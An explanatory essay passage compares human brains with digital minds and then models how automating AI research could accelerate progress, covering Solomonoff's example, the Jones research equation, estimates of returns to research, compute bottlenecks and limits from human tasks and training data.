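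People also need far less text than language models to become competent. At 100,000 words per book, reading 7,280 books in a lifetime comes to about a billion tokens. Genewein and colleagues mention training collections of three trillion tokens, about 3,000 times as many. Few people read anywhere near 7,280 books, and children can hold a conversation long before they can read.

One objection is that children learn from much more than text. Zheng and Meister estimate that the light-sensitive cells of the eye can transmit over a billion bits per second. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. At a billion bits per second, that is roughly 600 times the data in three trillion tokens.

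But most of that data teaches the child nothing new. Zheng and Meister give the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes. The experience rewired part of the kittens' visual cortex, but it could have taught them only that lines in their world fall within a range of 40 degrees instead of 180, which is about two bits of information. Evolution also shaped the brain before birth, so it may be fairer to compare a model's training with evolution and childhood together. People probably learn more from each example than current AI does, but the size of the gap depends on what counts as an example.

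Trained models can learn a new task from a few examples in their input. This narrows the gap with brains, but developers usually freeze a model's stored numbers after training, so what it learned from the examples is gone when the next conversation starts. Further training can damage skills the model already has, whereas people keep learning as they work and usually keep their older skills. Genewein and colleagues still count continual learning among the clear practical limitations of AI in 2026. Developers partly get around this limitation by letting models save notes and look them up later, which works well for facts but less well for skills that are hard to put into words.

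This weakness also limits the digital advantages. Developers can deploy a million copies of a model today, but the copies won't steadily improve from shared work unless someone solves continual learning or keeps retraining the model. More compute makes retraining easier, but it doesn't guarantee a solution to continual learning.

The brain also has the advantage of a body. Jiang points out that someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few conscious choices per second, while the spinal cord, muscles and sense of touch handle thousands of fine adjustments. The 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister measure exclude this work. Copying doesn't help as much with physical skills, because robots with different hands or sensors would need to adapt what they received. Any mind that depends on physical experiments also has to wait for them, since faster computation doesn't speed up a chemical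 reaction.

### Narrow bandwidth and the abstraction barrier

Slow communication may have made human thought richer. Lawrence (2017), in *Living Together*, defines an intelligence's embodiment factor as the amount it can compute divided by the amount it can communicate. For a desktop computer, he uses about 10¹⁰ operations per second and a connection of 10⁹ bits per second, which gives a factor of 10. For a person, he uses 10¹⁸ operations per second and 100 bits per second, which gives 10¹⁶.

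His figure for the brain is a thousand times Carlsmith's central estimate, but using Carlsmith's would still give a factor of 10¹³. According to Lawrence (2026), people communicate at 2,000 bits a minute and machines at 600 billion.

Lawrence argues that people have to build detailed models of the world and of one another because they can share so little of what they think. He describes someone who comes home to a partner whose mother has been seriously ill and starts making the partner's favourite hot drink. When the kettle boils, the partner bursts into tears. Neither has spoken, but each has understood what the other knows. A machine that can transmit everything has less need for such models, so it may never form them, or may form very different ones.

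Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human writing already seems to give models a working grasp of human concepts, though they are unsure whether this is enough. Lawrence's ratio also depends on which channel one counts. GPT‑5.6 Sol writes at most about 2,800 bits of text per second. Even if it used the computing power of only one H100, it would perform more than 10¹¹ operations per bit, which is much closer to Lawrence's figure for a person than to his figure for a desktop computer. Language models therefore have a narrow output channel too, though they take in training data faster than any person could.

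Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, suspects that AI systems trained on human concepts can recombine those concepts but can't form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues discuss this hypothesis of an "abstraction barrier" and consider a model trained on as much text as modern ones, but with only the scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. If they are right, current models may learn existing human knowledge very well without being able to go much beyond it.

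The thought experiment shows less than it seems to, because no person with the same library could have reached general relativity alone either. The theory took centuries of work by many people, who ran experiments and built on one another's results. A fair test would give a large group of AI systems laboratories and let them do a comparable amount of work. Genewein and colleagues also argue that even if each system stopped near human level, many of them working together could go far beyond it. They add that learning through direct interaction with the world might remove the barrier.

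Machines have already produced results that were not in their training data. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, and the company's AlphaEvolve found faster ways to multiply matrices. But people arguably supplied the rules and concepts in both cases, so these examples don't show whether a machine could come up with a concept as new as "force" was in physics.

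Lerchner's hypothesis rests on his argument in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) that physical processes count as computation only when someone who has experiences divides them into meaningful symbols, so computation can't itself produce experience. PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) reports his statement that this is not his employer's view. In *Computation Enables Action*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, a critic calls it absurd to think machine consciousness is impossible, since there is nothing magical about biological brains. The dispute matters to the comparison between digital minds and brains only if forming new concepts requires consciousness. A machine without experience could still outperform people at every task that has a checkable answer.

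### Could biology keep pace?

Genetic selection is the slowest way to improve brains. Parents who use IVF can have their embryos' DNA tested and choose among them. Researchers in Israel estimated in 2019 that the embryo with the highest genetic score would have an IQ about 2.5 points above the average of its siblings. Much better genetic predictions of IQ might multiply that gain several times, but each round of selection takes a human generation, so only about three rounds fit into the rest of this century. The philosopher David Pearce, who favours biological enhancement, expects the gains from changing inherited genes to take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years.

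In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) puts more hope in adults editing their own genes with the help of computers. They could use their improved minds to design further edits, a biological version of Good's feedback loop. There is little evidence for this. Scientists have made mice learn better by adding copies of one gene, but the mice also became more sensitive to pain. Pearce concedes that proper trials in people would take decades. It would take years to learn whether an edit had worked, whereas developers can test a change to a model within days.

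Brain-computer interfaces, which record or stimulate neurons, have made faster progress. In 2023, two Californian teams reported implants that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words per minute for people who could no longer speak intelligibly. These speeds are an enormous gain for them, but less than half the pace of a spoken presentation. Zheng and Meister expect healthy people to gain little, because people think no faster than they speak. Caltech's *Thinking Slowly*, an article about their work, suggests that brains would communicate through such an interface at the same 10 bits per second.

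Jiang is more cautious, because all existing measurements come from people using their natural bodies, so a faster stream of thought might exist that nobody has measured. But he also expects diminishing returns, because an implant with more electrodes can pick up words that someone is only considering or has decided not to say, and the person still has to confirm which ones they mean. Putting skills into a brain is harder still. A recording of one pianist's brain activity wouldn't fit another person's hands, muscles and habits, so brain stimulation might speed up practice but couldn't replace it.

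Cultured neural tissue would not be limited by the size of the skull. In 2022, the Australian company Cortical Labs and its academic partners reported that about 800,000 neurons in a dish, about a hundred-thousandth of the number in a human brain, had learned to play a simple version of the video game Pong. The neurons improved within minutes but still played badly. Larger cultures would need oxygen and nutrients throughout the tissue, and their neurons would still fire at biological speeds. Nobody can yet copy what one culture has learned into another. Cultured tissue might eventually use little power and learn efficiently, but it would probably lack the speed and the copying that give digital systems their lead.

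### Merging with machines

Kurzweil expects people to keep pace with machines by merging with them. Pearce suspects that the division between biological and artificial minds is false, and predicts "symbiosis" rather than replacement.

If people merge with machines, comparing humans with machines would make little sense, but one could still compare biological with non-biological thinking. Neurons would perform some of an enhanced person's calculations and chips the rest, and an engineer could estimate each share. After the millionfold expansion of intelligence that Kurzweil predicts, almost all of the civilisation's thinking would be non-biological, even if every thinker considered themselves human.

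Whether such a person has merged with the machine depends on the connection. If the brain still handles about 10 bits per second, it can set goals and approve results while the machine does everything else, which is more like managing a very large staff than having a larger mind. The merger Kurzweil describes needs a much richer exchange, in which machine processes become part of how someone thinks. No interface built so far comes close, and such an exchange may require a faster stream of thought, a possibility Jiang leaves open.

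A merged mind would also be slow wherever it depended on the brain. If the biological part accounts for a tenth of the time a task takes, even an infinitely fast machine part can make the task only ten times faster. People with merged minds who compete with fully digital systems would have to leave more and more decisions to their machine part or fall behind.

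## How AI that improves AI could accelerate

The speed of digital minds and the ability to copy them would matter most if they did AI research. AI systems could propose experiments, write the code and analyse the results. Some results would let AI run on less computing power or make it better at research. The same chips could then run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which would find the next improvement sooner. Good's argument did not specify how large each improvement would be or how long it would take, and later researchers have tried to model both.

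*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the loop with a toy model. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and the first two papers make AI software twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes three papers because the easiest improvements are gone. Two researchers can write them in a month and a half. If every doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, each takes three quarters as long, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

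If each doubling instead takes three times as many papers as the one before, while the workforce only doubles, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5. Eth and Davidson call this a "fizzle." Research gets harder in both cases, so we can't tell from that alone whether progress will speed up.

### Solomonoff's example

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published an early calculation of this kind in 1985. Genewein and colleagues credit him with the first discussion of self-improving AI whose growth heads towards infinity. Ord (2026) describes the calculation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*.

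Suppose engineers take two years to double the speed of computers, and AI systems then take over their work. After the first doubling, the AI systems think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. These times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, so computers would become infinitely fast after four years. The thirtieth doubling, which would make them about a billion times faster than at the start, would come about an eighth of a second before the four years were up.

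Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite in this way, but the example shows how a feedback loop could produce growth faster than any exponential. It assumes that doubling the speed of computers never gets harder and that a faster computer is ready as soon as someone has designed it.

### Three loops of different lengths

In Solomonoff's feedback loop, AI improves through hardware, but it could also improve its own software on existing chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* distinguishes three feedback loops.

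The shortest loop is the software loop, in which AI systems find better algorithms, training methods and data. Ord notes that redesigning the program that gives a model tools and instructions can take seconds, while improving a model's initial training takes months.

In the chip-technology loop, AI systems design better chips and better machines for making them. Even with existing factories, a new chip usually takes a year or more to get from design to data centre. Replacing a basic manufacturing method takes far longer. For example, Ord expects a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuits on today's chips, to take decades.

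In the chip-production loop, AI systems and robots build more chip factories, whose chips run more AI systems. A factory takes years to build, and someone also has to make its equipment.

Forethought, a research organisation, judges that the software loop has about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself. It puts the chance at about 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgements rather than measurements. The software loop is the fastest but has the lowest chance, possibly because each software improvement needs a new idea, while a second factory can copy the first. The slower loops would still have time to affect progress this century, since a loop that takes three years could repeat about 24 times before 2100.

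### The research equation

Most recent models of the software loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress:

**dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)**

Here A is the level of technology. In the software loop, this means how much research labour AI systems supply per unit of compute. The left-hand side is the rate at which A rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity.

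The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.52 times as fast, because some of them repeat one another's work or spend time coordinating. Running the same researchers twice as fast avoids this loss, so λ should be closer to 1 when better AI speeds up researchers than when it adds more of them.

The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth that a given workforce can achieve by 29%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) mentions two gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and balancing model size against the amount of data. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern in chips. Keeping up Moore's law,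 the doubling of the number of components on a chip about every two years, took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

When people do the research, L grows slowly. When AI systems do it, L equals C × A, where C is the compute that runs them. Putting this into the equation gives:

**dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)**

If C stays fixed, the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), and the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β (λ/β exceeds 1). Solomonoff's example has λ = 1 and β = 0, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

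With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes 93% as long as the last. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes 7% longer than the last. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

| Total gain | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 doublings (about a thousandfold) | 3.7 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| 20 doublings (about a millionfold) | 5.6 years | 10 years | 21 years |
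| 30 doublings (about a billionfold) | 6.5 years | 15 years | 49 years |
| Infinite | 7.5 years | never | never |

The small differences between these values of λ would be hard to measure, and the three curves would look similar for the first few years. Even the slowing loop reaches a billionfold gain within 49 years if nothing else stops it. Machines could therefore improve enormously this century without the improvement accelerating. However, the equation puts no upper limit on A, and real software presumably has one.

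### Returns to research

The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, is the number of times AI efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Eth and Davidson write this ratio as r, but Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. The two are easy to confuse because both exceed 1 when λ exceeds β. For λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.1, but for λ = 1 and β = ⅓, they are 3 and 1.67.

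Moore's law shows that returns can be high even where ideas get much harder to find. Over the same four decades, the number of researchers rose 18-fold, a little over four doublings, while the number of components on a chip doubled about twenty times, so returns were close to 5. With those returns, Solomonoff's four years become 4.7 if λ is 1 (which makes β 0.2) and 8.3 if λ is 0.5. Harder ideas alone therefore weaken his example only slightly. The time and money needed to manufacture each new generation of chips are a bigger problem for it.

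The returns determine whether growth accelerates, but how quickly it does so also depends on λ. Eth and Davidson ignore duplicated effort, so their examples have λ = 1. In that case, with returns of 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last. If the first takes a month, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. With λ = 0.5 and the same returns, each doubling would take 79% as long as the last.

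At returns of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so if the first takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. AI software would still improve about 30-fold in under a year. Eth and Davidson think this may be comparable to how much leading AI systems have recently improved each year from software and hardware together. They expect a fast start because the computers that trained an AI system could run a huge number of copies of it. Full automation of AI research could therefore bring a large one-off jump in speed even if progress slowed afterwards.

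### Estimates of the returns

Researchers can estimate the returns to research effort while people still do most of the work. If efficiency and effort have both grown at steady rates, the returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

Eth and Davidson estimated efficiency from studies of progress in algorithms. The compute needed to train image-recognition systems to a fixed standard halved every 9 to 16 months, depending on the study. It halved about every 8 months for language models and every 4 to 6 months for machine translation. They estimate that efficiency doubles about every six months when they include improvements that developers make after the main training. They measure effort by the number of human researchers in the field. Their estimates of returns range from 1 to 4, and they conclude that software is probably improving faster than the effort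 behind it is growing.

Other estimates are mostly lower. Tadepalli lists Erdil and colleagues' estimate of 0.83 for chess programs, and Ho and Whitfill's estimates of 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. These results are not fully independent, because Davidson and Houlden's paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues.

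Tadepalli also objects to the equation itself. If L is simply C × A, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, so some number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. To avoid this implication, Tadepalli splits research into many tasks and measures two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI systems can do, and efficiency is how much work they do per unit of compute on those tasks.

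An intelligence explosion needs both capability progress and efficiency progress. If AI systems could do 90% of research tasks and had unlimited compute, people would all move to the remaining 10%. Research could then go at most 10 times as fast as with people alone if extra work on one task could not make up for less work on another. If tasks can partly replace one another, as in Tadepalli's main calculation, the ceiling is about 370 times. Capability progress raises this ceiling, but a fixed number of chips still has to do all the automated work, so only efficiency progress adds AI labour.

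Tadepalli therefore calculates separate returns for capability and efficiency. For each doubling of cumulative research effort, capability returns count how many times the ceiling doubles, and efficiency returns count how many times the supply of AI labour doubles. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Progress accelerates in the long run only if both returns exceed 1.

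The capability figure is based on time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Tadepalli uses a doubling time of 131 days and attributes 46% of the growth to software rather than additional compute. Working out how much more research longer horizons would automate also requires knowing how much of AI research consists of long tasks. Tadepalli estimates this from only 15 test tasks that took people more than four hours. Including the 12 tasks that took between one and four hours would lower the capability returns to about 1.4, which is still above 1. Nobody has measured how well AI labour can replace human labour across research tasks, so that input comes from models of the wider economy.

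Tadepalli bases half of the efficiency estimate on the falling price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. With the effect of cheaper hardware subtracted, efficiency by this measure grew by a factor of 3.2 a year. Tadepalli divides the other half among three studies of training. Two found that training efficiency doubled every eight or nine months. The third retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, and found that most of the gains appeared only at large scale. The gains that didn't depend on scale multiplied efficiency by only 2.6 over eleven years.

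That third study lowers the average, and without it the efficiency returns would be about 1.26 instead of 1.07. The measure of effort matters even more. Tadepalli divides by staff growth at leading laboratories, where staff grows about 2.4-fold a year. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year, and using that figure would raise the returns to about 4.4. Counting the compute laboratories use for experiments as part of the effort would lower them to 0.8. Much of the disagreement between published estimates could come from choices like these.

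If λ is 1, returns of 1.07 mean that each doubling takes only 4% less time than the last. Each doubling takes 66% as long as the one before at the top of the interval, and 2.3 times as long at the bottom. Tadepalli also varied all the inputs at random within their plausible ranges, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 draws. Tadepalli warns against treating that share as the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too noisy and come from past AI development. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws, which is a more robust result. In the model, people also still do some tasks at every level of technology, and the model leaves out AI systems that are better than any person at judging what to research.

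These estimates cover only the software loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds two kinds of feedback. Progress in one field of research makes research in others more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if all the loops together overcome diminishing returns, so it could happen even with software returns slightly below 1. In a simple simulation with all software research and 5% of research in other sectors automated, the equations reach infinity within six years. Davidson and colleagues find that tasks AI can't yet do don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. The simulation is based on recent trends in AI progress, so its reliability is limited by theirs.

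### Growth faster than exponential

Growth is super-exponential if its percentage rate keeps rising, and singular if it would also mathematically reach infinity at a finite date. In the research equation, super-exponential growth is always singular, but Ord shows that this is because A has a fixed exponent and isn't true of super-exponential growth in general.

| dA/dt is proportional to | How A grows over time | Type of growth |
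|---|---|---|
| A^0.9 (for example, λ = 0.4, β = 0.5) | roughly as t¹⁰ | slower than exponential |
| A | exponentially | exponential |
| A log A | double-exponentially | super-exponential, but not singular |
| A^1.1 (for example, λ = 0.6, β = 0.5) | as 1/(t* − t)¹⁰, infinite at time t* | singular |

In double-exponential growth, the exponent itself grows exponentially. A quantity could grow from 10 to 100, then to 10⁴, 10⁸ and 10¹⁶ in equal intervals, but it stays finite at every date. Ord found that Kurzweil had proposed the A log A equation in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec. The equation would apply if A were the number of researchers and each researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of that number. Kurzweil preferred it partly because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

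This exception is narrow, since a little duplicated effort would change the type of growth. But Ord argues more generally that the research equation treats feedback as continuous, as though each tiny improvement immediately helped to produce the next, when real feedback comes in steps. If a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the volume rises about every tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone, while in AI a step can take months.

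Generation time is the time from one AI system to the successor it helped build. If it never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of generations can occur before any given date. Each adds a finite improvement, so the total is also finite, however large the improvements become. Growth can therefore become infinite by a finite date only if generation time shrinks towards zero.

The time each trip around the loop takes also has to shrink fast enough. If successive trips take 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on, the total time grows without limit, so ability never becomes infinite at any finite date. If they take 1, ¼, 1/9, 1/16 of a year and so on, infinitely many trips fit into less than 20 months. Ord's only other condition is that the improvements add up to more than any fixed amount, and adding the same amount each time would be enough. If every trip takes six months but multiplies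 ability by a larger factor than the last, the doubling time shrinks but the loop isn't singular.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) reaches a similar limit with a different model. He borrows the reproduction number from the study of epidemics and uses it to compare how strongly a gain in AI research ability boosts later research with how quickly that research gets harder. When the number is above 1, the effect of a small gain grows from one development cycle to the next. If the number is 2 and a cycle takes six months, the effect can double no faster than every six months, however much money or compute laboratories add.

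Burtsev also finds that the loop can pass through several organisations. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain 0.5 from each other's, neither would accelerate alone, but the pair would, because their combined reproduction number is 1.2.

### Solomonoff's example with a minimum generation time

Solomonoff's example meets both of Ord's conditions because each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last. If no doubling could take less than three months, the first four would still take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, but every later one would take 3 months. After four years, computers would be 32 times as fast as at the start instead of infinitely fast.

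Suppose AI systems take two years to double in speed, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, down to a minimum of three months. Once they reached that minimum, they would get 16 times faster every year. Ten years after the start, they would be about 540 million times as fast, and they would reach a billionfold gain three months later. If the minimum were a year instead, they would be only 512 times as fast after ten years, and a billionfold gain would take 31 years. At the original pace of one doubling every two years, it would take 60. A minimum doubling time rules out a mathematical singularity, but it still allows an enormous gain this century if improvements keep coming.

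Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have made training and experiments more efficient, so later generations could take less time. Ord agrees that this could produce a period of accelerating growth, but expects training time to reach a minimum eventually. Limits on experiments and data could raise the minimum time per generation further. An AI system could improve in a shorter loop by rewriting the program around its model every few seconds, but it would probably run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stayed the same.

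He describes how an explosion might unfold if each round of AI improving AI produced the same percentage gain. At first, human research would drive exponential progress. As AI systems took over more of the work, the time between generations would shrink from human towards machine timescales, and growth would be super-exponential. Once that time could shrink no further, growth would be exponential again, but much faster. Finally, the system would approach some limit, such as the best that neural networks can do with the available compute, and the curve would level off into an S shape.

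If Ord is right, the acceleration would be temporary even in a successful intelligence explosion. Its effect on the final level of machine intelligence would depend on how much room for improvement was left when generation times stopped falling. That room might be far smaller than the physical limits of computing allow, since weaknesses in the AI systems that started the loop could also stall it.

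Early data from an explosion wouldn't show how it ends. Monthly growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% would look like the start of a singularity, but if they kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, growth would stay finite at every date. Progress can also be dangerously fast without accelerating. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

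### How the choice of measure changes the curve

The shape of all these curves depends on what A measures. For example, chess players and programs have Elo ratings, which are logarithmic, so each extra 100 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by about 1.8. A program that gains 100 points a year therefore improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in odds.

Switching to a logarithmic scale can therefore change whether progress counts as super-exponential, but not whether it is singular, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity. Ord calls two measures similar if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. If there is a singularity on one measure, there is one at the same time on any similar measure.

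The research equation mostly describes efficiency, which differs from some measures of intelligence. Even with unlimited computing power, today's kinds of AI might perform poorly at work whose quality no program can score. Ord therefore says the standard models describe a labour explosion. They may still give a lower limit on progress, because AI systems could also research how to make themselves more intelligent, but nobody has yet modelled that research well.

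Some measures could reach infinity without anything strange happening. Suppose a system makes one mistake in 100 tasks, then one in 10,000, and finally none. The average number of tasks between mistakes would become infinite, but the success rate would only have risen from 99% to 100%. Ord says METR's time horizon behaves in a similar way. An infinite time horizon would mean that a system could complete tasks of the kind METR tests, however long, without failing. It might still be unable to learn continually or form original ideas, and other systems might solve much harder problems with far less compute.

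## What could slow or stop the acceleration

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* how quickly AI research would speed up if AI systems did all of it and nothing else held it back. They use returns to research of about 1.4 and assume that AI software first takes 4.5 months to double in efficiency. Under these assumptions, each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, and after about a year and a half progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

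The inputs include a λ of 1.40, but the research equation limits λ to at most 1. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping the same returns lengthens the time to almost two years. That would still be very fast, so only a strong constraint would make much difference. The equation already allows for ideas getting harder to find, but it leaves out several other things that could slow the loop.

### Experiments need chips as well as researchers

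A shortage of chips could slow AI research, because researchers need chips to run experiments. Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers and enough chips for ten experiments a month. If every useful result takes one researcher and one experiment, a thousand AI researchers using the same chips would still produce only ten results a month. But the extra researchers might choose better experiments or stop hopeless ones early, which would partly make up for the shortage.

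Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, neither input can replace the other at all. If it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and adding more of only one of them can't raise output above a ceiling. If it is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. A standard formula for the pace of research, with compute K and labour L given equal weight, is:

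**pace = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ**

The table shows how many times faster research would go if labour grew while compute stayed fixed.

| Increase in research labour | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 | 35 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 | 330 |
| 1 million times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 | 320,000 |
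| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

The first column is close to an estimate for American manufacturing that sceptics have used as a guide to AI research. If it applies, even an unlimited number of AI researchers would speed up progress by a factor of less than six.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate σ for AI research itself, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. σ is above 1 if laboratories respond to a 1% fall in the relative price of compute by raising compute per worker by more than 1%. Their first model gives 2.58, which means that researchers can easily replace compute.

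Their second model gives an estimate of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers can't replace compute at all. The model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest AI models. Those models grew so quickly that such an experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their research money on compute, which suggests that hiring more people was a poor replacement for it.

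Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and almost no direct data on research compute. They assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, and they acknowledge that it could badly distort the second estimate. If the first model were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the result, but it did.

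Whether software progress can run away depends heavily on which model is right. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, it can do so only if it would also have done so with a fixed number of human researchers, which they find implausible.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a good reason to doubt the second model. Over the previous ten years, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer frontier-sized experiments, but algorithms kept improving. Forethought also argues that estimates from manufacturing measure the effect of hiring more workers, while AI researchers could also become more intelligent and think faster.

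Forethought thinks σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. If so, a shortage of compute would have little effect at first but a large one once labour had grown about 100,000-fold. It tentatively gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

The ceilings in the table also depend on weighting labour and compute equally. Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending. Giving compute that weight lowers the ceiling for σ = 0.83 from 32 to under 8.

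Fixed compute can prevent an explosion even when there is no ceiling. Ho and Whitfill calculate that, at σ = 1, fixed compute cuts the returns to research to a third of their value. Their estimates of 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models would fall to 0.42 and 0.63, and progress would slow. This assumes that better software doesn't reduce the compute each experiment needs. If doubling the efficiency of software let the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, the reduction in returns would disappear.

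Whether it does depends on how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. Researchers can already predict some features of large models from very small ones. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training uses a lot of compute and relatively small gains when it uses little, so small experiments could have made it look less useful than it is. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes such innovations as a compute bottleneck, but calls the evidence shaky. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovers.

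A more basic limitation of current AI agents is that they are poor at designing experiments. For this reason, they didn't benefit when *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reran eight research tasks with much more powerful chips. An automated reviewer's average score for their work fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26. We can infer little from this about expert-level AI researchers, which could use extra compute much better and might run short of it.

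### Tasks that people still have to do

Suppose AI systems can do 95% of the work in a research project instantly, but people still have to do the other 5% at their usual speed. A project that used to take 100 days now takes five, so research goes 20 times as fast. Improving the AI systems at the tasks they already do can't speed it up any further, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law. To make research 100 times as fast, the AI systems would have to do 99% of the work instantly. If they did 95% of the work at only ten times human speed, the project would take 14.5 days.

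With the partial substitution between tasks that Tadepalli assumes, the limit at 95% automation would be about 2,200 times rather than 20 times. But the number of chips also limits how much automation helps. In the same model, suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of 900 more. Automating more tasks helps until AI systems can do 90% of them. At that point, the laboratory has the equivalent of 1,000 researchers, and further automation only spreads the same computing power over more tasks.

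The usual reply is that AI systems will keep learning to do the remaining tasks. If nothing can substitute for the tasks left to humans, the limit on acceleration doubles each time AI systems take over half of them. In Davidson and colleagues' growth model, fast enough automation could overcome this limit. But Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate. One candidate is research taste, the ability to judge which questions are worth pursuing.

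*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates whether AI already helps AI research enough to accelerate its own progress. It measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. To sustain an acceleration without more people or compute, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. The paper puts the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers. Over ten points, 9% gains compound to a 2.4-fold increase in productivity, compared with a fourfold increase at 15%. This rough estimate suggests that AI does not yet improve research productivity enough to sustain the acceleration, but that could change because the gain per point has been rising.

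### Training data and ways to grade the results

Language models learned mostly from text that people wrote, and developers are running short of it. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Models can generate more text, but Genewein and colleagues report that simply training each model on the previous one's output can stop improvement or make the models worse. Experts can write new examples, but they may struggle to demonstrate work beyond their own abilities.

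Developers can partly replace human data with more compute. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks which ones succeeded, and developers train the next model on the successes. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers quickly. In biology, checking an idea may require a slow, expensive laboratory experiment, and the result may be unclear.

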